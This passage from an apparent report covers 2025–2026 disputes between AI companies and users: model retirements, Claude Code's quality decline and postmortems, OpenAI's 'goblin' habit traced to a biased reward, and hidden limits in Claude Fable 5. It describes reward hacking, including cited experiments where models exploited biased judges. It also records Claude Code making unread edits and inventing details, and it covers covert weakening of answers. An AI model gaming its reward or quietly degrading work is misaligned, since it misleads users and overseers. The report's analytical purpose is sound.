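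Anthropic kept more closely to its stated terms. It promises developers at least 60 days' notice, and the dates on its *Model deprecations* page show that it gave this notice for all eight models it retired in 2026. These dates apply to its API, and people who use only the chat app might never see the page.

| Product | Announced | Withdrawn | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 (API) | June 30, 2025 | January 5, 2026 | 189 days |
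| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (API) | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 61 days |
| ChatGPT's Standard and Advanced Voice Modes | November 10, 2026 | December 11, 2026 (planned) | 31 days |

Users still protested against the retirement of Sonnet 4.5. Some had adopted it after losing GPT-4o, according to IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition*. A petition titled *Anthropic: Consider giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 Legacy Status* asked the company to honor its 60-day rule and to keep the model permanently or release it as open source. Anthropic did honor the 60-day rule. The petition also said Anthropic had promised to try its best to bring retired models back, but the company had written only that it hoped to do so and was exploring the idea. Anthropic's commitments seem to have made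 attached users' arguments more polite and specific, but also to have led those users to expect an effort to bring models back, which the company had been careful not to promise.

Users keep objecting when OpenAI retires models and features. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) is another petition, against the loss of a voice mode that OpenAI had kept after complaints in September 2025. In late November, Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that fans of that model were calling its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. More notice is still worth giving because it lets people prepare, even though it doesn't make them want the new model.

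Some of GPT-4o's supporters have never stopped campaigning to save it. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes an October proposal that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods. The proposal's author complained that OpenAI had retired the model as outdated yet considered it too valuable to ever release. Publishing the weights would give these users permanent access, which even Anthropic has not offered. It would also prevent OpenAI from adding safeguards to a model that its officials had reportedly found hard to control.

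## Complaints that Claude had got worse, August 2025 to April 2026

While OpenAI was arguing with its users about which models they could keep, Anthropic's users complained in late summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 that existing Claude models were getting worse. Both times, Anthropic confirmed the decline after several weeks and published a postmortem, but denied users' suspicions that it had weakened Claude on purpose to save computing power.

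### Three server faults in 2025

Users had already complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had declined since its launch. Jason Clinton, an Anthropic employee, replied in a statement Willison reproduced that the model was a static file that never changed and that every server ran the same software. In August 2025, three server faults made Claude's answers worse even though the model file had not changed. InfoQ gives the dates and models, and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes the symptoms.

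- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic was setting up for much longer inputs. At first this happened to 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29 Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers, and two days later the share peaked at 16%.
- From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers caused errors while the model was choosing its words, and odd characters or broken code turned up in its answers. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 had this fault until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
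- For almost two weeks, a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, disturbed the step that picks out the most probable next words. Claude Haiku 3.5 therefore settled for worse candidates more often than it should have.

The first fault affected some users much more than others, which made it easy for them to disagree about whether Claude had got worse. Once a conversation had gone to a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too, so one person could get bad answers all afternoon while a colleague saw nothing unusual. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message sent to a wrong server, but this almost never happened to customers who reached Claude through Amazon's cloud.

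Anthropic opened an incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), in the first week of September, about a month after the first fault began. In it, the company thanks users for the reports that helped engineers isolate the bugs. On September 9 it wrote that the routing fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, which understated the actual figure of 16%. It also wrote that it never intentionally lowers quality "as a result of demand or other factors". Anthropic published the full postmortem on September 17.

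The postmortem made that denial fairly believable, because a plan to save computing power would be unlikely to put stray characters in people's code. However, a change Anthropic made on August 29 to manage heavy traffic did accidentally make the routing fault much worse. Willison welcomed the detail but thought Anthropic's reputation for reliability had taken "a notable hit".

### Suspicion returns

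By March 2026 programmers were complaining about Claude again, especially in Claude Code, and this time there was public evidence that Anthropic was short of computing power. On March 26 Thariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, announced that subscribers would use up their session allowances faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, to "manage growing demand". He expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before, according to VentureBeat (2026). Anthropic had also suffered several outages. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue chief had accused Anthropic, in a memo, of failing to secure enough computing power. OpenAI, as a competitor, had reason to encourage that idea, but the peak-hour limits supported it.

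Users began to talk about "AI shrinkflation", or paying the same price for a weaker product. Some of their evidence was poor. On April 12 BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, posted that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof that Anthropic had "nerfed" the model. Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks they shared, Claude's score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance.

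### Laurenzo's 6,852 sessions

The best evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. On April 2 she filed a complaint on GitHub that Claude Code had become too unreliable for complex engineering, along with an analysis of 6,852 sessions. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) contains the text and explains that Claude wrote it from that developer's own logs.

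Claude Code logs every action the model takes, such as reading or editing a file. The logs show that Claude checked its surroundings less and less before changing anything.

| | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 actions | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

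The analysis also estimated how much Claude was reasoning. Anthropic had begun hiding the reasoning in early March, but each block still carried a signature, a string of characters. Where both were visible, the signature's length had a correlation of 0.97 with the length of the reasoning. By this estimate, the typical block had shrunk 67% by late February, from about 2,200 characters to about 720.

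These data are far better evidence than screenshots, but they come from one developer whose work changed a lot in the same weeks. The developer went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to often running ten or more in March, across ten projects, with some agents starting others. The percentages in the table imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and about 15,000 in the last, so the "good" baseline is small. A script that caught Claude saying things like "good stopping point" fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the developer had built the script's list of phrases from incidents in the bad weeks.

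The report's author went further in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, and accused Anthropic of varying Claude's reasoning with the load on its servers and hiding the reasoning "so no one could notice". The report's own numbers don't support this very well. Claude's estimated reasoning was about 560 characters long in the first days of March and about 600 after Anthropic had hidden all of it, so there was no further drop when it was hidden. After March 8, Claude reasoned about 18% less at off-peak times than in working hours, the opposite of what rationing at busy times would produce. Reasoning was lowest at 7 p.m. Pacific, well outside the hours in which Anthropic had tightened its limits. The report treats the fact that reasoning varied more from hour to hour than before as a sign of rationing, but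 the figure for the most extreme hour is based on 13 blocks.

Other people in the discussion had noticed no decline. Several of them broke their work into small, well-specified steps, and one linked to an outside tracker that showed no decline either. Another user counted the swearing in their own messages, found that it had more than doubled, and concluded that either the model had degraded or they had become less patient.

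### Cherny's two replies

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on April 6 on both GitHub and Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He thanked the author for the depth of the analysis but disputed its main conclusion, writing that hiding the reasoning changed only what users saw. He said two other changes had probably caused the fall in reasoning. On February 9, Opus 4.6 had begun setting the length of its own reasoning, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. On March 3 (the postmortem gives March 4), Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium.

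Cherny described both as February changes, but the lower default effort came in March, so it can't explain a fall that appears in the logs in February. That leaves adaptive thinking, and within hours he had found a problem with it. He had asked users for records of bad sessions, and he read five from one user. He confirmed that this user had been on high effort throughout, so the lower default wasn't to blame. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it made things up, such as a version number, but it was right in the turns where it reasoned at length. Cherny said Anthropic was investigating and told people how to switch adaptive thinking off. One user reported that this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the sessions soon posted new failures.

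This was a partial confirmation, and most people who had read the denial probably never saw it. Anthropic had closed the GitHub complaint, and a user asked why Cherny didn't post the finding there, since not everyone reads Hacker News comments. Another user defended him, noting that the two replies were five hours apart and that new data had arrived in between. That seems fair to Cherny, but he had also written "This is false" on X in reply to the charge that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code, and that flat denial was circulating much more widely than the admission that some turns got no reasoning.

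### What the April postmortem confirmed

On April 23 Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes to the product around the model. Each also affected a developer kit and a related tool, Claude Cowork.

| Change | Dates | What Anthropic wanted | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits, and allowances that lasted longer | Claude seemed less intelligent |
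| Deleting old reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | A cheaper, quicker return to idle sessions | The deletion repeated on every turn |
| A limit on answer length | April 16 to 20 | Less wordy answers from the new Opus 4.7 | Scores fell 3% on one evaluation |

The second change was meant to save work when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made an edit. Anthropic's servers also keep recently processed text in a temporary store, called a cache, so that they don't have to process it again for each follow-up message. After an hour of inactivity, the cached text has expired and the server must process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning once at that point, but because of a bug, Claude Code went on dropping it with every later message.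 Users affected by the bug got less for the same money, because Claude had less and less memory of why it was doing what it was doing, and the deletions stopped the cache from working properly. Anthropic believes the cache problem is why some people's allowances drained so fast.

Anthropic called this a corner case. Willison, who had 11 such sessions open when he read the postmortem, estimated that he spent more time in stale sessions than in new ones. An automated tracker that starts a new session for every task would miss the bug.

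The third change limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in final answers. It lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%, a much smaller drop than some outsiders claimed. Dave Kennedy, chief executive of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. The two figures measure different things and may both be accurate.

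### What it left unexplained

Users were right that Claude Code had got worse, but it is less clear how many of their complaints these three changes explain. Anthropic had reported what share of requests its worst 2025 fault affected, but it gave no such figure in April 2026. It did say that an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning had suppressed the deletion bug in most command-line sessions, so many users may never have had it.

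The postmortem also left out adaptive thinking, 17 days after Cherny had linked it to invented answers. In the logs Laurenzo submitted, the number of files Claude read per edit had fallen to 2.8 by the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. Some people reported the same decline in Opus 4.6 when they used it through other companies' tools, though Anthropic says its API was unaffected.

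By Anthropic's dates, nothing on the list was in effect between April 10 and 16, the week when press coverage of the complaints took off. The coverage may have lagged behind the problems, or some users may still have been affected. The April 7 changelog entry lists a return to high effort for business customers and people paying through the API, as VentureBeat reported, but not for individual Pro and Max subscribers. Unless Anthropic made that change for them without listing it, they stayed on medium effort for longer than the postmortem suggests.

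InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes two further complaints. Users said that Claude Code gave some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. One user also said that instructions to be brief remained after the April 20 fix, but the phrases they quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the word limits Anthropic had removed.

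### Was it done to save computing power?

The deletion bug looks like an honest mistake rather than an attempt to save computing power, since it made the servers reprocess text they could otherwise have reused. The lower default was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic's own tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results, but the company chose it because it was much faster and helped users stay within their usage limits. In the postmortem, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". This is true if "models" excludes the settings they run on, but that distinction matters little to users whose code has got worse.

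It is hard to tell whether Anthropic also wanted to save its own computing power, because reasoning that uses less of a customer's allowance also uses less of that power. Cherny had called medium effort a sweet spot on a curve of intelligence, delay and cost. Anthropic told Axios that the change had nothing to do with limits on computing power or with its unreleased model Mythos (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026). A week later it told Fortune that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic's API had recently been available only 98.95% of the time, and that the spot price of renting AI chips had risen 48%.

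So Anthropic had a motive to secretly weaken Claude to cope with demand, as it was accused of doing, but nobody has produced evidence that it did. The default was the same at every hour of the day, and when Anthropic rationed Claude because of demand in March, it said so. The milder suspicion that cost influenced the choice of default is quite plausible, and Anthropic came close to saying as much.

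### Announced and still called hidden

Anthropic had announced the lower default. It was the first of three items in the notes for version 2.1.68, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, and a dialog box in Claude Code explained it. Users still accused the company of hiding it. On March 12, Chaban (2026) wrote in *Claude Code Defaults to Medium Effort Now. Here's How to Fix It* that Anthropic had "quietly" changed the setting, though the same post gave the number of the version whose notes announced it. Nolan used the same word in Fortune. A user replying to Cherny on Hacker News said they had not known about the change until the quality of Claude's work "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day.

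One reason is the number of changes. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists ten versions of Claude Code in the nine days from April 10 to 18, and the entries for April 16 contain more than 30 items. Most people who use a tool for work don't read all that. They look at the changelog once something has gone wrong, as Chaban seems to have done, and by then a change listed the previous week looks like one the company tried to hide.

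The wording was also a problem. The entry said which setting had changed, described medium effort as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and said it worked well for most tasks. It did not say that answers would be slightly worse, even though Anthropic's tests had found that they were. Pro subscribers using Cowork or the desktop app also had no way to change the default.

After the first complaints, Anthropic added startup messages and made the effort selector more visible, but most users stayed on medium effort. They may have been content with it, but Cherny's team concluded that it had to change the default back.

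The changelog was also incomplete. The entries for April 16 list a change to what Ctrl+U deletes but omit the new limit on answer length, the change that hurt Claude's coding. Anyone who took Anthropic's advice and relied on the changelog would have missed it. One commenter quoted by InfoQ asked the company to at least tell users whenever it edits the system prompt.

Anthropic was accused of concealment even though it had announced the change, as OpenAI was after its blog post about switching sensitive conversations. A changelog lets a company prove later that it disclosed a change, but to inform users, Anthropic would have had to tell them plainly in Claude Code that the tool would now think less and do worse on hard problems unless they changed a setting. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. Its weekly digest for late May 2026 gives the default effort of the new Opus 4.8 in its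 opening lines, though that default was high, so Anthropic had no bad news to report.

### Seven weeks

Fifty days passed between the first change and the postmortem. Kennedy told Nolan for *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026) that he was glad of the effort but that "a month to get this out is crummy". LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) quotes Rajesh Jethwa, technology chief of the consultancy Digiterre, who said developers rarely interpret silence charitably. He wanted notices during a problem, even before anyone knows the cause.

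Anthropic gave reasons for the delay. It had started investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. Many employees were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Two unrelated experiments masked the deletion bug, and finding its cause took over a week.

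These reasons explain March much better than mid-April. Anthropic fixed the deletion bug on April 10. The next day, according to VentureBeat, Shihipar wrote that the company had not found evidence for the strongest claims about Claude's quality. He may not have known about the fix, or may not have counted forgetfulness among those claims. When Axios asked about the complaints for an article published on April 16, Anthropic still referred it to a March 6 post about the effort setting, which users could adjust. By then the company had known for at least six days that a bug had been making Claude forgetful.

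Anthropic may have wanted to first finish its investigation, which found the harm from the length limit on about April 20. But in September 2025 it posted what it knew in an incident log eight days before the full account was ready. It could have posted a similar note on April 10 to tell thousands of puzzled programmers that their complaints had a cause.

### After the postmortem

Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits. This suited the harm because the bug had used up part of people's allowances, but it didn't make up for the hours they had spent repairing bad code. Anthropic also promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the public version. These promises are sensible responses to the failures it described, but outsiders can't check whether it keeps most of them. Anthropic did not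 promise to announce every change to the prompt.

Anthropic also set up an account on X, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions, and said it would post the same updates on GitHub. It can publish findings like Cherny's about adaptive thinking there, but people who follow neither will miss them, much as they missed the changelog.

The accusations did not ease in the first days after the postmortem. Nolan reported that it had done "little to calm" customers, some of whom had already canceled, or to quell speculation about computing power. One user thanked Anthropic for the postmortem but didn't trust that the company had fixed everything. Another found it suspicious that the admission came on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. InfoQ reported that some people on Hacker News gave Anthropic credit for the detail, while one commenter suspected that shorter waits were an excuse for cutting costs.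 Willison accepted the account, as he had OpenAI's long explanation of GPT-4o's flattery.

Users repeatedly said they had been "gaslit" in the weeks before April 23. Muratcan Koylan, who works at the AI company Sully.ai, complained that both the Claude Code team and other users had been gaslighting anyone who raised concerns, until people questioned the quality of their own work. A detailed list of causes doesn't address that complaint, and Anthropic didn't apologize for its earlier replies. It told Fortune that it rejected any suggestion that it had not been transparent. Less than two months later, critics accused it of "secret sabotage" over limits it had built into Claude Fable 5 without telling the people they affected.

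## OpenAI's account of the goblin habit, April 2026

On April 29, 2026, six days after Anthropic's postmortem on Claude Code, OpenAI explained why its models kept mentioning goblins. The habit didn't upset users much, but *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a faulty reward signal in more detail than the other postmortems in these disputes do.

### "Never talk about goblins"

Users noticed the goblins well before they found any instruction about them. After GPT-5.4 was released, the Hacker News user pants2 complained in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* that ChatGPT used the word in almost every conversation, in phrases such as "legal goblins". One commenter suggested that goblins were a compact metaphor for messy systems, and another guessed that OpenAI had planted the word as a watermark.

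Blood (2026) reports in *Why Did OpenAI's ChatGPT Keep Gabbing About Goblins* that on April 27 a developer who posts as arb8020 found a strange line in the public files of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Willison (2026) quoted it the next day: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The only exception was for creatures unmistakably relevant to the user's request.

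OpenAI had published the line without explaining it, so people started guessing again. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* raised the possibility that the creatures were canary words, which developers plant to detect attempts to hijack a model, but suggested that such words would be more random. It also reported that some people suspected a publicity stunt. Nik Pash, who works on Codex, replied that "it really isn't a marketing gimmick" and confirmed that the model's overuse of "goblin" was one reason for the line. Landymore's *OpenAI Strangely Concerned About Goblins* reported that Altman joked about training GPT-6 with "extra goblins".

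OpenAI published its full explanation only two days after arb8020's discovery, but it had first measured the problem more than five months earlier.

### How OpenAI traced the habit

In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming.

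The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that goblins were especially common in responses to users who had selected Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's preset personalities. Its system prompt called for "playful use of language" and told the model to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Dividing each group's share of goblin mentions by its share of responses shows how uneven the distribution was.

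| | Share of responses | Share of "goblin" mentions | Mentions relative to the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2.5% | 66.7% | 26.7 times |
| All other responses | 97.5% | 33.3% | 0.34 times |

Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other responses (26.7 divided by 0.34).

That ratio alone doesn't show that training caused the habit. People who want a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games, and a prompt that demands playfulness could produce odd metaphors by itself. The change between model versions is better evidence. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart comparing goblin mentions in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Mentions rose by 3,881% with the Nerdy personality, 737% with Quirky and 453% with Cynical, but barely changed or fell slightly with Professional and Efficient. Users' interests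 are unlikely to have changed enough within a few months to explain the roughly fortyfold rise with Nerdy.

OpenAI then used Codex to compare the training scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

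An unbiased reward would favor the creatures in about half of the datasets. OpenAI didn't say how many datasets it had examined, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21. If there were 21 and they were independent, an unbiased reward would favor the creatures in 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time. The bias was therefore probably real, but the percentage doesn't measure how strong it was.

### How the goblins got out

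OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt. To find out why goblins also appeared without that prompt, OpenAI tracked how often they appeared during training with and without it. The rate rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, though it was much lower without the prompt.

OpenAI thinks a feedback loop contributed to the habit. The reward favored playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. OpenAI then reused some of the model's answers as examples to imitate in later training, which made the model still more likely to mention them. When OpenAI searched the examples it had used for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

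GPT-5.5 provides the clearest evidence that the habit had spread. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it.

Experiments by other researchers make the two main steps of OpenAI's account more believable. For the first step, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests in which researchers deliberately biased an AI judge toward certain words and trained a model on its scores. On both datasets, the model learned to exploit the bias. Its score from the biased judge kept rising while its score from an unbiased judge stalled or fell. Some of the affected models hardly declined on a general benchmark, so a company could easily miss such a fault in its usual tests.

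For the second step, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to say "Goblin" under different system prompts, citing OpenAI's account as their reason in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. A model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" went on to mention goblins under many other prompts. When the training prompt was playful, the habit stayed more contained, and the model's goblin rate was 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others.

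That result seems to count against OpenAI's account, since Nerdy was a playful prompt too. But the researchers also trained a model to say "Goblin" with no system prompt, then trained it again with a more specific system prompt. The gap between that prompt and the others then shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. If OpenAI's models behave similarly, goblins in the general training examples could have made later Nerdy training spread much further. The comparison is loose because Zhao and colleagues used imitation rather than rewards, and their models were far smaller than ChatGPT's.

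### The fixes and an incomplete notice

OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it added the instruction to Codex as a stopgap. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who like the goblins. The stopgap may not have fully worked, since PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* mentions a user who still saw goblins afterward.

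In mid-March, OpenAI had also retired the Nerdy personality. In its release notes, copied by Devicebase, the company said this was "to simplify options and improve response quality" and did not mention goblins. In April it listed the retirement among the steps it had taken to end the goblin habit. It may not have known in March that the Nerdy reward had caused the habit, or it may have thought "response quality" was a sufficient explanation. Also in March, OpenAI (2026) was more open about another verbal habit, GPT-5.3 Instant's teaser phrases.

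### What OpenAI disclosed and withheld

OpenAI explained what the faulty reward was for, which answers it wrongly favored, how consistently it favored them, and when it applied. It also quoted part of the Nerdy prompt and admitted that the habit had spread beyond its intended setting. In its May 2025 postmortem on flattery, OpenAI had named a reward based on user ratings but published no measurements of the reward's effect.

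OpenAI's account gives no absolute rates and does not separate the effects of the prompt, the reward and the reused examples, as Bogdanovici points out in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*. Without absolute rates, an increase of 175% could mean that mentions of goblins rose from one in 100,000 responses to about three in 100,000, or from one in 100 to about three in 100, which would annoy far more people.

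OpenAI also did not say who or what assigned the scores. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributed them to human evaluators, but OpenAI did not, and companies also use AI models as judges. People who rewarded a whimsical phrase because they enjoyed it would be a different problem from an automated judge that wrongly counted "goblin" as a sign of nerdiness.

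### Should companies publish details of their rewards?

Publishing such details lets outsiders test a company's explanation. If OpenAI had described the reward only as "a training issue", Zhao and colleagues would have had much less to test.

Details matter even more for habits that users can't easily spot. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people noticed this habit only because it involved a single noun. A misplaced reward could instead change how often a model uses its tools or how it frames an ambiguous question, which no user could find by searching old chats for a word. The essay also values OpenAI's account as confirmation, from a leading company's real products, that a model can pick up an accidental feature of a reward and carry it into unrelated situations. Researchers had mostly argued this in theory or shown it in small experiments.

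Companies have reasonable objections to disclosing such details. Competitors could copy a successful training method, and people who knew exactly how a reward worked might try to manipulate it, for instance by coordinating ratings. Lawyers could also quote the figures. OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users, and a statement such as "our reward favored answers that encouraged dependence in three quarters of datasets" would help the plaintiffs. Readers might also assume that the company wanted whatever behavior it had rewarded, even if it had rewarded it by accident.

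The first two objections apply mainly to publishing the full recipe. A company can state what a reward was for, the direction and size of its error, and the situations in which it applied without revealing how to build it. The goblin account includes most of this, but not the size of the error. The legal objection is harder to answer, and it is strongest in the cases where users most need the information.

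Publication also doesn't make the figures verifiable. Only OpenAI has the training scores, so outsiders have to take the 76.2% on trust.

### The reception

Much of the coverage was friendly. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* would have preferred OpenAI not to use its new tools for removing such habits: "Keep AI weird, I say." The article also quotes a post by the professor Ethan Mollick from the day before OpenAI published its explanation. Mollick concluded that "AIs are weird" after inferring from the Codex instruction that the model must otherwise mention goblins a lot.

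Critics mostly accepted the explanation and worried about what it implied. Mother Jones compared the goblins to Grok's replies about "white genocide" and complained that OpenAI wanted less regulation while admitting it was still learning how its models worked. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, blamed pressure to release models quickly with too little testing. He told Northeastern Global News that "we're lucky if it's goblins" rather than white supremacy or encouraging suicide.

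At least one conspiracy theory persisted after OpenAI's explanation. A commenter on Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene* proposed that OpenAI was using goblins as a safe group on which to practice controlling how its AI treats particular groups of people. Another commenter called this ridiculously speculative.

### Why this is weak evidence for angrier disputes

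Most people were already joking about the goblins before April 29, and OpenAI had joined in, so there was little hostility for its explanation to reduce. Nobody measured suspicion before and after the explanation either, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had found the right way to explain itself.

OpenAI's claim that it had acted "unknowingly" was also easy to believe, because it had no obvious reason to want goblins apart from the attention. The claim would be much less convincing in a dispute over flattery, which may bring users back more often, or over shorter reasoning, which saves computing power. In those disputes users want to know the company's motive, and measuring the reward would not reveal it.

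Users also hadn't lost a model they loved, though some had lost the Nerdy personality and might have asked why the March notice didn't mention the goblins. The users who campaigned for GPT-4o would probably have treated such an omission as proof of deceit.

The disclosure also posed little risk to OpenAI. It had already removed the reward, and the story made its researchers look like skilled investigators. Companies can choose which faults to describe this openly, and they have a strong incentive to choose the funny ones. Readers would therefore learn little about the faults companies prefer not to discuss, even from a long run of well-received accounts like this. A harder test would be for a company to publish the same kind of figures about a reward that had kept people chatting for longer, while its users were still furious about it.

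## Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 and the later claims of sabotage, June to December 2026

Six weeks after OpenAI explained the goblins, Anthropic faced a largely true accusation of deliberate, hidden interference. When it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it weakened the model's answers to some requests about AI development without telling the users who made those requests. It apologized the next day. In November, users accused newer Claude models of sabotaging their work. Anthropic denied this, but by then some of its most expert users had stopped trusting the company.

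### One paragraph in 319 pages

Anthropic disclosed the limits in Fable 5's system card, the safety document it published at launch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the disclosure took up one paragraph of the card's 319 pages. The limits applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the infrastructure used to train large language models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and Anthropic wrote that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

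In the launch announcement, Anthropic said that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would handle requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on another's answers). It added, "Users will be informed whenever this occurs," as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on LessWrong, says the announcement left out the hidden limits. Someone who read only the announcement could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic told users about every restriction.

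Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected around 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send much more than average, which would make the real share lower.

Anthropic justified the limits in its system card by pointing to recent models' ability to "accelerate their own development" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). It added that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that the limits would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms. Anthropic later told WIRED that the limits kept foreign adversaries from eroding the US and its allies' lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them.

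Critics thought the policy mainly protected Anthropic's business. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was still letting itself use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. The safety argument works only if Anthropic is a safer place for such research than its competitors, and people outside the company had little reason to assume that. The critics also had some basis for suspecting a commercial motive, because Anthropic had mentioned competing models in the system card.

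### The apology

The blogger Jonathon Ready drew attention to the paragraph, and a backlash began within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". According to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect pointed out that firms testing models for safety and reliability could have been affected too. A tester who unknowingly received weakened answers would have published a wrong measurement.

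Anthropic reversed the policy so quickly that Fortune rewrote its story. Goldman's article first appeared on June 10 as *Anthropic accused of 'secret sabotage'* and later included the company's apology, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic said that "starting this week" flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 and developers using the API would see the reason for a refusal. That wording leaves it unclear whether the hidden limits ended on the day of the apology or slightly later.

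Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the limits, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The company said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them to find ways around them. It said that hidden safeguards can target requests more narrowly, which had let it release the model quickly with "very few false positives".

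This is a real advantage of hidden safeguards, and Anthropic warned that visible limits would catch more harmless requests. But only the company could know how many harmless requests the hidden version had caught. A researcher whose answer it had wrongly weakened would have had no reason to complain about a safeguard, though they might have complained that Claude wasn't very capable.

Such a change can be hard to notice. After the reversal, a commenter on the LessWrong post reported that Claude had switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, and that the work was so good they would not have known without the notice.

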